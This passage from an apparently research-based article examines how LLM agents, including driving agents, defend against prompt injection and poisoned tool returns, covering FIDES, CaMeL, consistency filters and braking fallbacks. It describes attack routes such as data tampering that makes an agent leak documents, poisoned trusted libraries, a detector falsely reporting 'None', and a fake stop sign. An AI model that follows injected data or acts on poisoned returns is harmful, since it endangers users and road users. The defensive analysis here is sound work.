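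With its policies switched on, FIDES stopped every prompt injection attack in AgentDojo, a standard set of tests. This result is firmer than a filter can offer because the policies don't depend on recognising an attack. But it only concerns attackers who tamper with data to make the agent do something it shouldn't, such as leaking a document. Costa and colleagues assume that function descriptions are trustworthy, and by default they treat replies to the user as inconsequential. Their policies can require a trusted recipient for a message while letting its text depend on a web search, so a false statement from that search would reach the recipient without violating any policy.

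*Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (2026) explains that CaMeL, an earlier system by Debenedetti and colleagues, also keeps untrusted returns out of the planner's context by putting them in variables. In *From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026), a survey of 71 works, Wang, Zhang and colleagues write that CaMeL separates the agent's sequence of actions from the data it handles and restricts how outside data can influence the agent's behaviour. They describe defences of this type as aiming to stop untrusted data from having unauthorised influence over actions, which does not include detecting false data.

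In a car, either way of labelling the detector's returns would cause problems. If they are labelled trusted, a false "None" is trusted too, and the car drives on. If they are labelled untrusted, FIDES blocks every manoeuvre that depends on them, including those based on genuine returns. Costa and colleagues let a policy accept untrusted answers that carry very little information, such as a yes or no, because one bit leaves almost no room for a hidden instruction. But a false yes or no about whether the road is clear is still enough to cause a collision.

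*Agent-Sentry* (2026) traces each argument of a call to the user's prompt or to an earlier return, and assumes that only functions on its untrusted list can return text written by an attacker. A poisoned entry in a trusted library breaks that assumption. The similarly named *AgentSentry* (2026) notes that harmless and injected content can arrive through the same authorised function with much the same recorded history. Treating everything the function returns cautiously can remove evidence the agent needs. The approach is still developing, and *Flowsh* (November 2026), a command-line environment for agents, uses the same trusted and untrusted labels for data.

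The survey by Wang and colleagues distinguishes between a record that data influenced an agent's decision and a record that the data justified it, since data can influence a decision without giving a good reason for it. Software can log which returns went into which calls, and it can test whether a decision depended on a return by replaying the run with that return changed. Logging cannot settle whether the evidence justifies the conclusion, which is a matter of judgement.

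Tracking where data came from could still keep a planner from counting one detector's report three times. Costa and colleagues describe a richer label that lists everyone who might have contributed to a piece of data, so every statement based on the same detector's report would carry that detector's name. Researchers have not tested this in a driving agent.

### When the agent rejects a return

When a check leads the agent to discard a false return, the agent has to manage without it. Zhang and colleagues found that how the agent manages can matter more than the quality of the check.

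Researchers tested a filter that repeats each query and accepts a return only if the answers are consistent enough. With Qwen2.5-7B and a high rate of misleading results, the filter rejected nearly all of the misleading results, and the researchers detected none that it wrongly accepted, but the agent's answers improved only a little. With Llama-3.1-8B, the filter made the answers worse. A plain warning that results might be unreliable brought modest gains.

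The two models differ in how well they do without any evidence. On HotpotQA, Qwen scored 22.3 with no evidence and Llama only 2.9, although with honest results they were fairly close (44.8 and 39.1). A rough calculation shows why that matters. Let *H*, *N* and *M* be an agent's scores with honest, no and misleading evidence. Suppose a share *q* of tasks come with misleading evidence, and a filter rejects a share *d* of the misleading evidence and *r* of the honest evidence. Its effect on the average score is:

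gain = *q* × *d* × (*N* − *M*) − (1 − *q*) × *r* × (*H* − *N*)

Suppose one task in ten is affected and the filter catches every misleading result. For GPT-4o, which can answer many of the questions unaided, the filter is worth having unless it rejects more than 42 per cent of the results that aren't misleading. The limit is 8.7 per cent for Qwen and 0.9 per cent for Llama, which scores 0.1 with misleading evidence and hardly better with none. Zhang and colleagues call their evidence directional, because the pattern didn't consistently meet the threshold they had set in advance.

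Another weakness of their filter is that it can miss a poisoned detector. It looks for answers that change when the agent repeats a query, and a detector that always returns "None" gives the same answer every time.

The agent must also be able to use the fallback. In one experiment, Kaynar and colleagues allowed agents to repair the permissions on a file they needed but couldn't open. DeepSeek-V4's success rate rose from 9.7 to 81.9 per cent, while Llama-3.1-8B's rose from 0 to 4.2 per cent.

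### Slowing down and stopping

An agent driving a car can't use what it learned in training to determine whether someone is crossing the road now, but it can brake without knowing what is ahead.

Slowing down is often the better first response. Braking distance grows with the square of speed, so a car that brakes at 7 metres per second squared needs about 14 metres to stop from 50 kilometres an hour but only 5 metres from 30. The lower speed also gives other sensors more time to detect the pedestrian. If none of them does, the car will still hit the pedestrian, but at 30 kilometres an hour it will have about a third as much energy as it would at 50.

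The drawback of these checks depends on how often they make the car slow or stop unnecessarily. If a car ran a check every ten seconds with Hudson's false alarm rate of 7 per cent, it would raise a false alarm about every two and a half minutes. False alarms would probably be more frequent on empty roads, which caused most of Hudson's. Unnecessary braking also endangers the people behind. In one of Hudson's tests, GPT-4 chose to slow the car rather than stop it for a pedestrian who suddenly appeared, because a full stop might have caused the vehicle behind to hit it.

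An attacker may want the car to stop needlessly. When Song and colleagues added a false stop sign to the scene, GPT-4 noticed something odd in 90 per cent of tests but avoided stopping in only 13 per cent. They counted the stops as successful attacks. Requiring the car to stop whenever its sources disagree would prevent some collisions, but it would also let anyone able to falsify one source stop the car.

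Where the car stops matters too. Braking in its lane requires almost no information but leaves the car standing in traffic. Pulling over gets it out of the way if the roadside is clear, but an agent like AgentDriver would have to use the same function library to check that.
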